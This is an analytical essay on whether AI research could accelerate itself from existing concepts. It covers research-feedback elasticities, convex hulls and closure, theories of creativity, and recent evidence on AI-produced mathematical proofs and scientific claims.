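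How much this matters depends on whether thinking can substitute for experiments. Suppose research effort *R* depends equally on labour *L* and experimental computing power *E*, both starting at 1:

*R* = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*E*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

A high *ρ* means that *L* and *E* can easily replace each other, while a negative *ρ* means that each is of little use without the other. If *L* rises to 1,000 while *E* stays at 1, research effort rises 266-fold with *ρ* = ½. As *ρ* approaches 0, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *E*, and effort rises 32-fold. With *ρ* = −1, effort only doubles, and more labour cannot raise it past that. In the square-root case, growth accelerates only if *r* exceeds 2. With *ρ* = −1, no value of *r* keeps growth accelerating for long.

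Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this from changes in the prices of labour and computing power at AI companies, but Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Charles Jones makes the same objection about the economy in general. He expects "weak links" to slow any acceleration until machines have taken over nearly all of them.

One answer is that better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model, the same chips can train twice as many models. The threshold for *r* can then fall back towards 1. This argument works only if small experiments are informative about large models. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that much algorithmic progress shows up mainly in large training runs, which suggests that researchers need ever more computing power both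 to find improvements and to benefit from them.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for that finding. Companies have had more chips every year, so they have had little reason to look for methods that work best in small runs. An AI told to improve itself on a fixed number of chips might look for those methods. This reply is plausible, but few people have looked for such methods, so there is little evidence of how many remain to be found.

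Better AI also earns money that companies can spend on more chips. This could keep the loop going if computing power became the bottleneck, but chip factories and power stations take years to build. Local opposition adds to the delay, and at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026. Two of the paper's economists reviewed the possible bottlenecks in data, computing power and experiments in a research note published by METR (2026) in July. They didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

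### Measuring the whole loop

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues put the available numbers together. They ask whether AI progress would speed up even if outside inputs, such as human researchers and training chips, stayed constant, and they call this a "self-sustaining acceleration". Their method is to draw AI research as a network of causes and multiply the strengths of the links around the loop. Each strength is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In the version they fit to data, progress accelerates if

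(software efficiency gained from research effort) × (research effort gained from AI capability) × (AI capability gained from software efficiency) > 1.

The first factor is *r*, which the economists put at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. Judging by past models, doubling the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points to the index, and the economists assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. This makes the third factor about 6.5. They have almost no evidence for the middle factor, so they work out how large it would have to be, and find that each extra point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15%.

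Cunningham and colleagues then compare this with a generous guess. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies couldn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, a doubling of software efficiency would raise research effort by 48%, but a self-sustaining acceleration would require 100%. They conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be getting stronger.

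The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, with research effort still tripling, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the gain of 9% a point is enough. But the economists think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true figure is twofold, the gain is about 4% a point, which is below both thresholds. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, so the latest models may contribute more. The calibration, which the July note calls "very loose", is better evidence about which quantities to measure than about how close the loop is to running away.

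The economists also distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving a training algorithm when a test immediately shows whether a change worked, from the broad abilities needed in the rest of the economy. They think narrow abilities could accelerate first. AI systems might then make steady progress on benchmarks but remain poor at the major breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in unfamiliar environments. Benson-Tilsen expects something similar, but Cunningham and colleagues allow that a narrow system optimizing only its test scores might come across an algorithm that learns from far less data and keeps learning after training ends. That discovery would raise the limit on how far a loop that began with existing concepts could go.

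## What combining existing concepts can reach

How far a self-improvement loop can go on existing concepts depends on what counts as combining them. Most people who think existing concepts are enough have in mind something more powerful than the blending suggested by the phrase "convex hull of human concepts".

### Averaging, adding and following rules

The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, where the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the hull is the triangle with those corners. The point (0.3, 0.3) lies inside it, because it equals 0.4 × (0, 0) + 0.3 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1). The point (1, 1) is the sum of two of the corners, but it lies outside the hull because its coordinates add up to 2, and those of any weighted average of the corners add up to at most 1.

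Adding can therefore reach points that averaging can't. Repeated addition can reach (40, 7), or any other point whose coordinates are non-negative whole numbers, but never (0.3, 0.3).

We can also choose some rules, apply them to the starting points, and keep applying them to the results for as long as we like. Mathematicians call everything we could reach this way the closure of the starting points under those rules. If the rules let us add, subtract and halve, we can get as close as we please to any point in the plane. But we can't reach a point above the plane, because nothing we started with has a third coordinate.

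Closure, meaning everything that can be reached from a starting set by repeatedly applying fixed rules, is a better model of how ideas combine. In Demski's deductive closure, the rules are rules of inference. Another kind of closure uses rules for joining small programs into bigger ones. A handful of simple instructions can be combined to make any program that a computer can run, so every possible AI program, including any superintelligent one, is already in the closure of concepts that programmers had in 1950. Existing concepts are enough in this sense, but they were also enough in 1950, so we can't use this to predict how soon anyone will find the right program.

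Nobody in the debate seems to believe that averaging alone would start FURSI. Demski has in mind inference and generalisation, repeated many times. The LessWrong reader who thinks creativity is mostly combination counts building blocks for making further building blocks as part of it. Benson-Tilsen grants models a weaker ability in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, accepting that they can combine their concepts in new ways and draw new deductions from them "in some scope". But he thinks that these concepts, unlike a person's, won't "grow or be reforged to fit new contexts". He expects every trained model to have a limit, well short of what people can do, beyond which it can't recognise or use a new analogy.

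### The hull has an edge

The convex hull of finitely many points, which is the set of all their weighted averages, is bounded. If every point is within 10 units of the origin, so is every weighted average of them. A system that could only blend a fixed stock of concepts might produce something new every day forever, since even a small triangle contains infinitely many points, but everything it produced would lie within the hull of the concepts it started with.

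A blend can be better than its ingredients, as bronze is harder than either copper or tin. The best blend of today's ideas about intelligence might therefore be far better than anything people have built. That could be enough for FURSI, which doesn't require improvement without limit. But nobody has given much reason to think the best blend is that good, and improvement confined to the hull would have to stop once it reached that blend.

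A better defence is that some existing concepts are methods for making new ones. "Look for a quantity that stays the same", "drop an assumption and see what follows" and "run a controlled experiment" are all old ideas, but they can lead to ideas that nobody has had. A system that used them well would keep adding to its stock of concepts, which would widen the range of ideas it could reach. Without something like this, the view that existing concepts are enough can't explain how a finite stock could produce an unbounded process.

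Some of its defenders say this, but not as an answer to the problem of the edge. The reader who mentions blocks for making further blocks comes closest, and Demski expects models to start inventing abstractions. But the reader who thinks powerful new concepts are rare has them appear only after AI has won.

Benson-Tilsen lists the convex hull claim separately from the claim that the training process is already "concept-gain-complete", which seems to mean that training can already give a model whatever concepts it needs. Anyone who starts from the convex hull claim and wants to argue for an unbounded process needs something like this stronger claim. They then have to show that models can form new concepts, an ability Benson-Tilsen thinks models mostly lack.

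### New data almost always fall outside

Researchers have measured convex hulls of data, rather than of concepts. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that a new example almost never lies in the convex hull of the training data when each example consists of more than about 100 numbers. The paper counts a new example as interpolation only if it lies in that hull. It questions the common belief that neural networks do well on examples that lie between their training examples (interpolation) and badly on examples that lie beyond them (extrapolation).

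Suppose we measure 1,000 people on 1,000 unrelated traits. A new person has a 99.8% chance of falling between the lowest and highest values on any one trait, but only about a 14% chance of doing so on all of them. Being outside the range on even one trait puts them outside the hull. Someone within the range on every trait may still be outside it, just as (1, 1) is outside the triangle even though both its coordinates are within the range of the corners' coordinates.

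*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that the effect occurs because, in high dimensions, nearly all of a shape's volume lies close to its surface. The outermost 5% of the radius contains about 10% of a disc's area, but 99.4% of a 100-dimensional ball's volume. A new point will therefore probably be near the surface, where the hull of the existing points is least likely to cover it.

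More data helps, but the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 for points spread evenly through a ball. In *d* dimensions, a new point will probably lie in the hull of the existing points only if there are more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* of them, which is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions.

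The same thing happens inside a trained network. Balestriero and colleagues used an image-recognition network that turns each picture into a list of 512 numbers. They compared 100,000 test photographs with a million training photographs, using a few of those numbers picked at random. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test photographs lay in the hull of the training photographs. With 20 numbers, 26% did, and with 30, 1% did. They conclude that today's networks extrapolate nearly all the time, including on tasks where they beat people, so whether an input lies inside the hull doesn't indicate how well a network will do on it.

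If we take the metaphor literally, neural networks can easily get outside the hull of their training data, but doing so isn't much of an achievement. An ordinary photograph of a cat lies outside the hull of a million other photographs, and nobody would call it a new concept.

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) objects that this result depends on the space in which we compute the hull. A house halfway along a curved road is between the houses at either end if we measure along the road, but it isn't on the straight line between them on a map. Similarly, a network's internal numbers may lie on a curved surface with only a few dimensions.

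To find those dimensions, he took small networks that classify handwritten digits or tiny photographs. Each had a layer of 128 numbers just before its output. He trained a second network, called an autoencoder, to compress the 128 numbers into a few and rebuild them. Eight numbers, and sometimes only four, were enough for the classifier to do about as well as before. In this compressed space, most of the test images did lie in the hull of the training images.

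Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compression can mislead. No corner of a cube, in any number of dimensions, lies in the hull of the other corners. But when they used eight standard methods to draw the corners of such a shape in two dimensions, the drawings made interpolation look much more common than it was. Bonnasse-Gahot's method is safer because he checks that the compressed version keeps what the classifier needs, but that doesn't make the compressed version's hull the correct one. Bending the space changes which points lie between which others, so both results can be right.

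The convex hull metaphor has a serious problem, because nobody has proposed a way to give concepts coordinates. Until someone does, we can't say whether general relativity lay in the convex hull of the concepts physicists had in 1900.

Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to the training examples predicted a network's accuracy better than lying inside the hull did. A point can be inside the hull but far from every example, or just outside it and close to several. If concepts work the same way, it makes more sense to ask how far a model can get from familiar ideas before it fails than whether it has left the hull. That fits Benson-Tilsen's remark about scope. But this is only an analogy, since the experiments tested image classifiers, not language models working out new ideas.

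### The number of combinations

The number of possible combinations grows so quickly with the number of concepts in each that faster testing soon stops helping. With 100,000 concepts, there are about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ sets of three. At a million tests a second, which is unrealistically fast for AI research, testing them all would take about five years, and testing all sets of four would take about 130,000 years.

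The machine must reject nearly all the combinations without testing them, which requires extraordinarily good judgement. Suppose 100 of the sets of three are valuable, and the machine recognises all 100 but also accepts one in every million worthless sets. Even at that low error rate, about 170 million worthless sets would remain mixed in with the 100 good ones. Testing them all at 10,000 experiments a day would take some 46 years.

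The search is far easier if partial success is visible. The machine could test all 5 billion pairs, keep the best thousand, and try adding each of the 100,000 concepts to each of those pairs. This takes about 5.1 billion tests, about 33,000 times fewer than testing every set of three. But it finds a good set only if two of its members already look promising together, so it would miss an idea that is worthless until all three parts are in place.

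The philosopher Margaret Boden made the same point about creativity long before today's language models. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she writes that a computer "could merrily produce novel combinations till Kingdom come", but that a combination is worth having only if some intelligible link connects its parts. Cartoonists used to draw Ken Livingstone, the first elected mayor of London, as a newt. The joke worked partly because he was known for his fondness for newts. A random pairing of a politician with an amphibian would nearly always fall flat. Boden thought a computer would need a store of knowledge as rich as ours, and equally subtle ways of making links and judging them. Language models now have plenty of knowledge, but it is less clear how good their judgement is.

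### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden calls this kind of creativity combinational and distinguishes it from two others. Exploratory creativity means finding new possibilities within a "conceptual space", an established style of thinking with its own elements and rules, such as chess, the sonnet or a theory in chemistry. Transformational creativity means changing the rules so people can have ideas that were unthinkable under the old ones.

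The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives her examples. Niels Bohr was combining when he compared the atom to the solar system. Dickens was exploring when he strung adjectives together to describe Scrooge, because English grammar allows any number of them before a noun. Arnold Schoenberg transformed music by dropping the rule that a piece must begin and end in the same key, and Nikolai Lobachevsky transformed geometry by dropping Euclid's fifth axiom. She also counts August Kekulé's discovery that the benzene molecule is a ring as transformation, because chemists had assumed that molecules formed open chains.

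Exploration, in Boden's sense, closely resembles finding everything that a fixed set of rules can produce. *Creativity identified with transformation*, a commentary on her work, quotes her as saying that familiar rules can produce a "merely novel" idea but not a genuinely original one. If self-improvement needs genuinely original ideas, existing concepts don't seem to be enough.

That conclusion depends on a sharp distinction between exploring a space of concepts and transforming it, which Wiggins (2006) finds unclear in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*. If a space already contained every possible concept, exploration could reach all of them and nobody would need to transform it. He suggests separating the rules that define what belongs in a space from the rules a particular person uses to search it. Two composers can work in the same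 style but search it so differently that one never comes near what the other finds. An idea that the style allows but hardly anyone could find may matter more than many changes to the style's rules.

Luke and Cronin argue in *Transformation Is All You Need* that nothing ruled out a ring structure for benzene, but it was so unusual that Kekulé was unlikely to think of it. They treat transformation as a second search, through different ways of organising the space of possible ideas, each of which makes different ideas easy to reach. They note that Wiggins calls this just "exploratory creativity at the meta-level".

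This objection seems right. Euclid had five postulates, so a program that dropped each one in turn could produce the starting point for non-Euclidean geometry within five attempts. Mathematicians took about two thousand years because they had to take the idea seriously and work out that the result was consistent and interesting. A simple operation on old ideas can therefore produce even a radical change of rules, but as with other combinations, the hard part is knowing which changes to pursue.

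Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, maintains that AI can model all three of her kinds of creativity. Her earlier essay describes programs that make random changes to their own rules and breed from the best results. She thinks making such changes is fairly easy, and that the hard part is stating clearly what we value. In her examples of evolving images, a person chooses the best ones.

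Luke and Cronin also suggest a reason existing concepts might be enough. People may need transformation mainly because they have little working memory and get stuck in familiar ways of thinking. If computers are much less limited in these respects, they may reach by ordinary search what a person could reach only by looking at the problem afresh. But Luke and Cronin don't test this, and a larger memory helps only a little in searching 10¹⁴ combinations.

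### Was angular momentum a recombination?

Benson-Tilsen proposed training a language model on text with every mention of angular momentum removed, to test whether it could work out the idea from examples. A commenter expected a near-future reasoning model to notice the same useful quantity in several problems and answer questions about it. Benson-Tilsen replied that this wouldn't surprise him very much, and that his example was confused. After looking briefly into the history, he was no longer sure what the experiment should remove from the text.

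The modern formula for angular momentum is **L** = **r** × **p**, where **r** is an object's position relative to some fixed point, **p** is its momentum (mass times velocity), and × is the cross product, a way of multiplying two vectors to get a third at right angles to both. For anyone who already has these three concepts, angular momentum is one of the 1.7 × 10¹⁴ sets of three, arranged in the right way.

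Newton had no cross product, and according to Sparavigna (2015), in *A Historical Discussion of Angular Momentum and its Euler Equation*, neither he nor the mathematician Leonhard Euler used the concept of a vector. Newton compared spinning tops with planets, which also keep moving for a long time because they meet little resistance. He also proved Kepler's law that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

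This law already contains angular momentum in another form. Suppose a 1 kg object moves in a straight line at 2 metres per second and passes 3 metres from a fixed point. Each second, the line joining the point to the object sweeps out a triangle with a base of 2 metres and a height of 3 metres. The triangle's area is always 3 square metres, however far away the object is. Twice the mass times this area is 6, which is the object's angular momentum in standard units. Newton could therefore have calculated the number for a single planet, but he didn't have one concept that covered planets, tops and objects moving in straight lines.

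The concept of angular momentum took shape gradually. In 1746, Euler and Daniel Bernoulli each proved that it is conserved for a small mass sliding along a smooth tube. Johann Segner introduced the moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to change a body's rotation, and Euler named it. In 1803, Louis Poinsot represented a rotation by a line perpendicular to the plane of rotation. William Rankine's manual of 1858 defined angular momentum in the modern sense. Sparavigna takes several of these dates from Wikipedia, but the process was long even if some are slightly off.

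Each step looks like a combination of ideas that were already available at the time. But several of those ideas didn't exist when Newton published his *Principia* in 1687, 171 years before Rankine's manual. So the modern concept of angular momentum wasn't a single recombination of what Newton knew. It may have been in the closure of what he knew, which includes everything people could reach by making new concepts and building on them. This supports the version of the view in which combination keeps adding to the stock of concepts, and counts against any version in which the stock stays fixed.

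A concept is also easy to call a recombination in hindsight, because we already know which ingredients to pick. Benson-Tilsen has come to think that most concepts are "big and multifarious and smeared out" across intellectual history. If his experiment left the cross product in the training text, the model would have little left to work out, but if it removed every related idea that came after Newton, the model would have to repeat much of the work of those 171 years.

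## Whether AI systems have formed new concepts

Benson-Tilsen turned his doubts about language models into three predictions in the comments on his 2023 essay. In the 2025 dialogue with Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen repeated them. He said that in the next few years models probably wouldn't

- come up, on their own, with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find about as interesting and relevant as the ones people come up with,
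- do insightful science on their own, or
- match the models of the day with 300 times less training data.

He never denied that a model might occasionally help someone find a concept. He would think AGI much closer if a model produced concepts as good as a human scientist's, about as often, in a field that needed them. For example, he said it would have astonished him if a model had been the first to think of the standard measures of curvature, which describe how a surface or a space bends. After another reader pressed him, he slightly softened the prediction about mathematics. He now found it plausible that models would show a partial, impoverished ability to form their own concepts, because feedback on some parts of that work comes quickly, but a large number of good concepts would still surprise him.

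### The connect-the-dots experiment

When the two men argued about this in 2025, Demski's main evidence was an experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested whether a language model can work out a fact that no single training document contains. They further trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on narrow sets of documents. In one version, the documents gave distances between known cities and an unknown city identified only by a code name.

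Suppose the unknown city is about 340 km from London, 880 km from Berlin and 1,050 km from Madrid. Each distance places it on a circle around a known city, and the three circles meet at Paris. The model had to infer this from distances scattered over its training data. When the researchers questioned the model, they showed it none of the distances and didn't let it reason in writing first. It could still say that the city was Paris and use that fact to answer further questions.

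Other models were trained only on the results of single coin flips and could then report whether the coin was biased. Models that had to infer an unnamed function could sometimes define it and calculate its inverse. But this kind of inference was unreliable, especially when the model was small or the hidden fact was complicated.

Benson-Tilsen thinks the models only attached a label to something they already had. The Paris version supports him, because the model already knew a lot about Paris and only had to learn that the code name referred to it. Another version of the experiment fits his description less well, because the researchers drew each example from a small set of functions and gave the set no name, so the model had no label to attach. The model did poorly on questions about the set, and even here, the hidden functions were ones it could already describe.

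Benson-Tilsen and Demski did not get this far in their argument about the paper. Benson-Tilsen suggested that Demski had skimmed the abstract and believed too much of it. Demski replied that he had talked to the author instead of reading the paper, and that he and Benson-Tilsen could easily check what it claimed if the answer mattered to either of them. By the end, both suspected that they meant different things by "creative".

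Demski then distinguished some of the abilities that people use that word for. He thinks models can combine learned concepts in useful new ways "to some limited extent", and expects larger models to do it better. He is less sure that models can create concepts during a task and so come to understand an unfamiliar subject better as they work. He says they may do this "basically not at all", and expects scale alone to help only a little. The connect-the-dots experiment is poor evidence about this ability, because the models learned through further training and what they learned could already be described in existing terms. It does show that models can do more than copy, since training put a conclusion into their weights that nobody had written down.

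### From finding papers to finding proofs

Mathematics has since supplied much stronger evidence, although an early claim was wrong. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that in October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website cataloguing these problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed.

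In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős. He had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the maximum grows only barely faster than *n*. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the model found an infinite family of arrangements with *n*^(1+*δ*) such pairs, for a fixed *δ* above zero. Any such *δ* refutes the conjecture, however small. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that *δ* can be 0.014, although *n*^0.014 reaches 2 only when *n* is about 3 × 10²¹. Nine mathematicians examined the proof and wrote a companion paper. One of them, Tim Gowers, called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics".

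Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions that the 18-page proof relies on a deep theorem that mathematicians already knew, so at least one essential part of the proof was an old idea. Because the proof checker Lean didn't have that theorem in its library, a later version of the proof in Lean had to derive it from first principles and ran to 1.2 million lines. The model applied a powerful known result to a problem that people had failed to solve for 80 years, which is impressive whether or not the proof also contains a new concept.

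In August, OpenAI published ten results from GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results also used ideas from recent papers, without properly citing them. OpenAI had said at first that the main problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

### The 68 Erdős problems

Results that companies choose to announce don't show how often their models fail. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore gave several models the same fixed set of 68 problems. Bloom picked them from the 652 still open on his site in August 2026, looking for the most difficult and interesting. A person who solved any of them would have a paper fit for a high-level journal.

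Each model got one attempt at each problem, with $300 to spend and 72 hours to work, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean. It had no internet access but could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247. Four other leading models solved none.

Epoch AI then let Astra try again with larger budgets and different set-ups, spending more than $220,000 in total. Astra solved five problems at least once, including the original two. It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts at those five, while all 172 attempts at the other problems failed. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the 14 successes would probably have been spread over about 13 problems. These figures count against a suggestion by one reader of Benson-Tilsen's dialogue that AI might mainly need more attempts to extend human knowledge,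 since Astra could usually solve a problem or couldn't solve it at all within its budgets.

A better model seems to have helped more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, after about two months. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI. But its model didn't have to work within the benchmark's budget, so we can't compare its performance directly with Astra's.

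The benchmark's more important limit for this question is that it doesn't measure whether a system had to form new concepts. Lean accepts any valid proof, whether it depends on a new concept or on a clever arrangement of known ones, so a high score would show only how much the system can prove.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The release that included solutions to so many of the Erdős problems appeared on 6 October 2026 and contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, nearly all from an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The 372 groups equal about 9% of the 4,000, but this isn't a success rate, because OpenAI may have left out correct solutions to minor problems. Andrew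 Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

Some of the claims are very large. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, and it implies that none of them has a real part above 1/2. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of a weaker statement, that none has a real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, said that a person who proved this would get "an instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics.

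The checking is far from complete. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors less than 24 hours after release. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) added that experts had detected a significant error before those withdrawals, and that other manuscripts had needed corrections for errors that invalidated their conclusions. About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but also expects errors, some possibly serious, among the proofs that no computer has checked.

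Even a proof in Lean doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study by Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues, who found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Someone learning the method from the paper might therefore be studying an argument that the computer never checked.

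On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. It released two for experts to examine but withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Nobody outside a small committee can yet say whether that proof is correct, let alone whether it contains new ideas.

An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*, said that almost every result in the October release came from one AI agent given one instruction, though some needed several tries. An average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The Navier–Stokes solution took about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent.

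New concepts also often begin with good questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the questions itself, because they doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of questions so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer when asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model did part of a mathematician's work that counting proofs doesn't measure. But generating specific questions is easy, as Benson-Tilsen shows with an imaginary program for defining topological spaces, and OpenAI selected the results that seemed worth publishing.

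The release poses a problem for a rule of thumb that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen offered in 2025: what an AI system does can be at most two of interesting (new and useful), superhuman, and general (reflecting understanding that really applies across different fields). If most of the proofs are right, the model's work is interesting, and much of it is beyond what people had managed. He could reply that it isn't general, because it is all mathematics. That reply has some force, but algebraic geometry and the theory of algorithms have little in common except that proofs settle their questions. Demski had expected the models of 2027 to do many of the things that make a clever doctoral student interesting, and he seems to have been too cautious about mathematics.

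### Theorems without concepts?

A proof can settle a question without giving mathematicians a concept they go on to use. In 1824, Niels Abel proved that equations of the fifth degree have no general solution formula like the quadratic formula. A few years later, Évariste Galois worked out which equations do have such formulas by studying which rearrangements of an equation's solutions preserve the relations between them. He called a collection of such rearrangements a group. Chemists now use groups to classify crystals, and physicists use them to classify particles, although neither subject involves fifth-degree equations.

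Benson-Tilsen's prediction is about achievements like Galois's, but so far mathematicians have mostly praised the AI systems for achievements like Abel's. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University believes the proof is correct and could help the field after serious rewriting, but that for now it "doesn't teach us much". The problem mattered partly because mathematicians hoped solving it would give them new tools. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on it himself, said deeper insight into the equations would probably yield "a new toolkit to understand complicated solutions to fluids".

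Opinions of the October manuscripts vary more. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of them as AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who couldn't make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. But Michael Douglas of Harvard thinks the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

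The construction behind the unit-distance result is the nearest thing to a concept that others have taken up. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that this work has already inspired further developments in both fields, and Sawin's value for *δ* is one example of people building on it. But OpenAI is describing the influence of its own work, and a construction that helps with a few related problems is a much smaller advance than a notion of curvature.

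Taken literally, the prediction that models wouldn't produce many interesting mathematical concepts has held up, but that isn't yet strong evidence that they can't. Galois died in 1832 and his main paper on the subject wasn't published until 1846, so we shouldn't expect a new concept in an October manuscript to be widely known by November. An unreadable proof may also contain a good idea that nobody has found yet. OpenAI published summaries of some of the model's reasoning, and the Lean proofs have to state their definitions exactly, so mathematicians could look for new concepts there and count how many of the definitions turn out to be useful in other proofs.

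Recognition by mathematicians may also be the wrong test, because a self-improvement loop could benefit from a concept that no person understands, provided that the next system can learn and use it. Benson-Tilsen grants that models probably already compress some of their data in ways that people don't, and that researchers might extract concepts from models by studying their internals. He expects those concepts to be oddly flat, to depend on far more data than a person needs, and to be unsuitable for much of what people do with their own concepts. Nobody has compared models' concepts with human ones closely enough to tell whether he is right.

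The results do weaken another of his claims, that a trained model can use its concepts only within limits well short of what people can do. In mathematics, models can now solve problems that people had worked on for decades. This supports the view that skilful use of existing concepts can achieve a great deal. It is weaker evidence that such use could start FURSI, because AI research has no equivalent of Lean that a system could use to check immediately whether an idea about intelligence is right.

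### Science outside mathematics

In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, a set of proteins that work together to carry out chemical reactions. But *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, published by The New York Times later that month, reports that a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

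The two accounts are partly compatible, since a model can help with a discovery that other people have nearly made. But neither describes a model doing insightful science on its own. In Anthropic's account, Claude only helped, and if the Copenhagen group is right, Claude started from the results of people who already knew a good deal about the answer. Claude's contribution might still have been valuable, but to measure it we would need to know what Claude added to the findings it received.

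Kirgis and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by using research questions whose answers nobody had published. The questions came from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the work in both cases. When the team repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

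This fits Benson-Tilsen's description of AI systems as good at well-defined work and poor at research judgement. However, there are only two cases, and people who have written a paper on a question may not be neutral judges of a rival answer. The result is also dated. GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the 68 Erdős problems in Epoch's test, so its performance in July is weak evidence of the research ability of the model behind the October manuscripts.

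Whether the prediction about science has failed depends mostly on what counts as science. If mathematics does, a model that settles hundreds of open questions after one instruction each comes very close to refuting the prediction, and the remaining doubt is about the word "insightful". For sciences that depend on experiments, neither the enzyme claim nor the work of Kirgis and colleagues refutes it.

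### Withholding a concept

It would be easier to tell whether a model invented a concept or found it in its training text if we knew that the text didn't contain it. Benson-Tilsen proposed an experiment meant to ensure this for angular momentum. The developers would keep text about momentum and rotation but remove the mathematics that joins the two.

Removing a concept from training data is hard because people can describe it without naming it. For example, a text might say that a skater who spins twice a second will spin six times a second if she pulls in her arms and cuts her moment of inertia to a third. A filter that searches for "angular momentum" would miss this sentence, but a model trained on enough similar sentences could learn that spin multiplied by moment of inertia stays the same. To be safe, the developers would also have to remove text about skaters, gyroscopes, planetary orbits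 and much of quantum physics.

But after cuts that deep, the model might fail because it never learned enough physics, and that would not be evidence that it can't form concepts. Benson-Tilsen called his example confused because it is hard to decide what to remove. The same difficulty would affect Byrnes's experiment with linear algebra, but less severely, because that experiment lets the model read about the subject later.

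A cutoff date makes the choice simpler. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a system only on text from before 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Researchers have begun to build models of this general kind, such as Ranke-4B (2025), a family of small models whose training text ends at various dates between 1913 and 1946. Its developers wanted to study how people of those times wrote and thought, not to test whether the models could make discoveries.

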